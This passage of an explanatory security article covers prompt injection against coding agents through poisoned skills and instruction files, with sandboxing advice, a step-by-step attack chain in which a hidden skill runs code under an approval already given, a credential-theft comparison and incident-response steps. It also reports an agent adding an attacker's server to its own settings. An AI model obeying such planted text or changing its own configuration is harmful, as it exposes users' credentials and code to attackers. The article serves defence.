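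Developers publish some injection results for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. The card's summary compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 without giving rates or separating poisoned web pages from poisoned instruction files, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would treat a hostile CLAUDE.md. Anthropic has since released two newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

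### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox applies the same limits to a command whether the user or an attacker prompted it. Anthropic's documentation for managed agents says that a model's behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). One part of Claude Code's sandbox limits which files the agent can reach, and the other limits its network connections.

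File limits and network limits each cover a weakness of the other. Li and colleagues describe a skill that Mitiga Labs published in February 2026 as a testing tool. It sent a developer's entire project to an outside server within four user interactions and left nothing in the audit log. A file limit wouldn't have helped, because a coding agent needs to read the project. A network limit would have blocked the upload unless the server was on the list of allowed destinations.

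Allowing an agent to contact a destination allows everything the agent can do there, as Exame points out. An agent that may download code from GitHub can usually upload files to it too. The Nx malware published its stolen data on GitHub, so an allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped it. A company can put a proxy between the agent and the internet that allows downloads from GitHub but uploads only to one repository, though somebody has to maintain those rules.

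The sandbox should also enclose the harness. In the GitSpawn flaws, the harness ran Git outside its own sandbox, and the attack through the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder used macOS's job launcher to get around Codex's controls. If the whole harness runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, Git runs inside it too and can't reach the Mac's job launcher. But some skills need wide access, for example to edit documents all over the disk. Li and colleagues would set the degree of isolation by the needs declared in each skill, but the skill format doesn't make those declarations binding.

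Within these limits, a harness needs to ask for approval less often, so users tire of the questions less quickly. It should still ask about changes to the agent's own settings, because they can affect every later session. One way is to keep the settings files read-only and ask before unlocking them. This would have helped in the Downloads case, where Codex added the attacker's MCP server to its own settings. Li and colleagues write that it would prevent flaws like CVE-2025-59536, but that is doubtful, because in that case the malicious settings arrived with the repository and the agent didn't have to change anything.

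An approval can also cover more than the user intended, as Li, Cui and colleagues demonstrated in Claude Code with a simulated user:

1. An artist asks the agent to build a website like a blog she admires, and she approves the download of the blog's source files.
2. The agent repeatedly needs Node, a program that runs JavaScript, to preview the site. She allows it for the whole session.
3. The downloaded folder contains a hidden skill. When the agent opens a file there, Claude Code automatically loads the skill's name and description.
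4. The agent decides that the skill fits the task. As the skill loads, the harness runs a command embedded in its text.
5. The command uses only programs she has already approved, so Claude Code doesn't ask again, and the attacker's code runs on her computer.

None of her choices was obviously careless. But Node can run any JavaScript it receives, so approving it for the session was almost the same as approving any program.

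### One skill on two machines

If these controls fail, a developer's agent could, for example, follow a poisoned skill and run the malware from the Paperclip campaign. The loss from such a failure depends on which credentials the agent can reach and how long those credentials stay valid.

The malware uploads a server login key, cloud credentials, a token for publishing packages and the project's .env file from the developer's laptop. If this happens on July 16 and the developer replaces the credentials on August 3, the day after the takedown, the attacker has 18 days to use them. In that time, the attacker could use the publishing token to release a poisoned package under the developer's name.

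In the second case, the same agent runs in a container that holds only the project folder and one token. The token expires after an hour and can only propose changes to one repository. The harness also needs a key for the model service, but a proxy outside the container adds that key to each request, so the malware can't read it.

| | Laptop with all keys | Container with one token |
|---|---|---|
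| Home folder | Up to 71 files to steal | Nothing to steal |
| Project folder | Up to 56 files to steal | Up to 56, unless the developer keeps secrets out |
| How long stolen credentials work | 18 days in this example | At most an hour for the token |
| What the attacker can do with them | Enter servers and cloud accounts, publish packages | Propose changes to one repository |

The project folder is the container's weak point. If its .env file contains the company's live database password, the malware steals it just as it would on the laptop, and that password doesn't expire after an hour. The developer should put only test passwords there. Restricting the network would help more, because the agent had to download this malware from the attacker's server. If the container can contact only the code host and the package registry, the download fails.

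The token's short lifetime protects less than the table suggests, since a program can use a token within seconds of stealing it. It mainly stops an attacker who collects credentials and uses or sells them later. If the container can request new tokens, malware inside it may be able to request them too, for as long as the container runs. The token's narrow rights limit the immediate damage, but the attacker could still propose a poisoned line for the project's AGENTS.md. If a colleague accepts the change without reading it, the line reaches the laptops of everyone on the project.

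### After an exposure

A registry can delete a skill from its own site, but Li and colleagues point out that the skill format has no way to revoke the copies on users' machines. Those users have to respond themselves. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious code ran. If it is unclear whether the code ran, Zenity recommends replacing every credential that was within reach. A sensible order is:

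1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine, but don't delete anything yet. An open session may still be following the instructions, and the files are evidence of what happened.
2. Find out whether the code ran. Zenity recommends searching network logs for connections to the attacker's servers and comparing them with traces on the machine. The Paperclip malware deleted itself afterwards, so its absence is no proof of safety.
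3. Replace the credentials from a different, clean machine and cancel the old ones. Malware on the original machine could steal the replacements as soon as the user typed or saved them. Publishing tokens and cloud keys come first, because an attacker can use them to harm other people.
4. Remove the planted text from every place the agent loads, including instruction files, memories, settings and other skills. The same text may be in several folders, as in the Paperclip campaign, and some skills get the agent to reinstall them after deletion.
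5. If the malicious code ran, erase the machine and reinstall its system. Check backups and synchronised settings before restoring them, since they may contain the same text.
6. Review what the attacker did with the old credentials, such as publishing packages, changing repositories or creating new cloud accounts.

Deleting the skill comes fourth because doing it first, as many people would, leaves the stolen keys working during the cleanup and may destroy the evidence needed to decide which keys to replace. Anyone who shared a project with the affected agent should also check their copy, because a planted line in an instruction file spreads with the project's ordinary updates.
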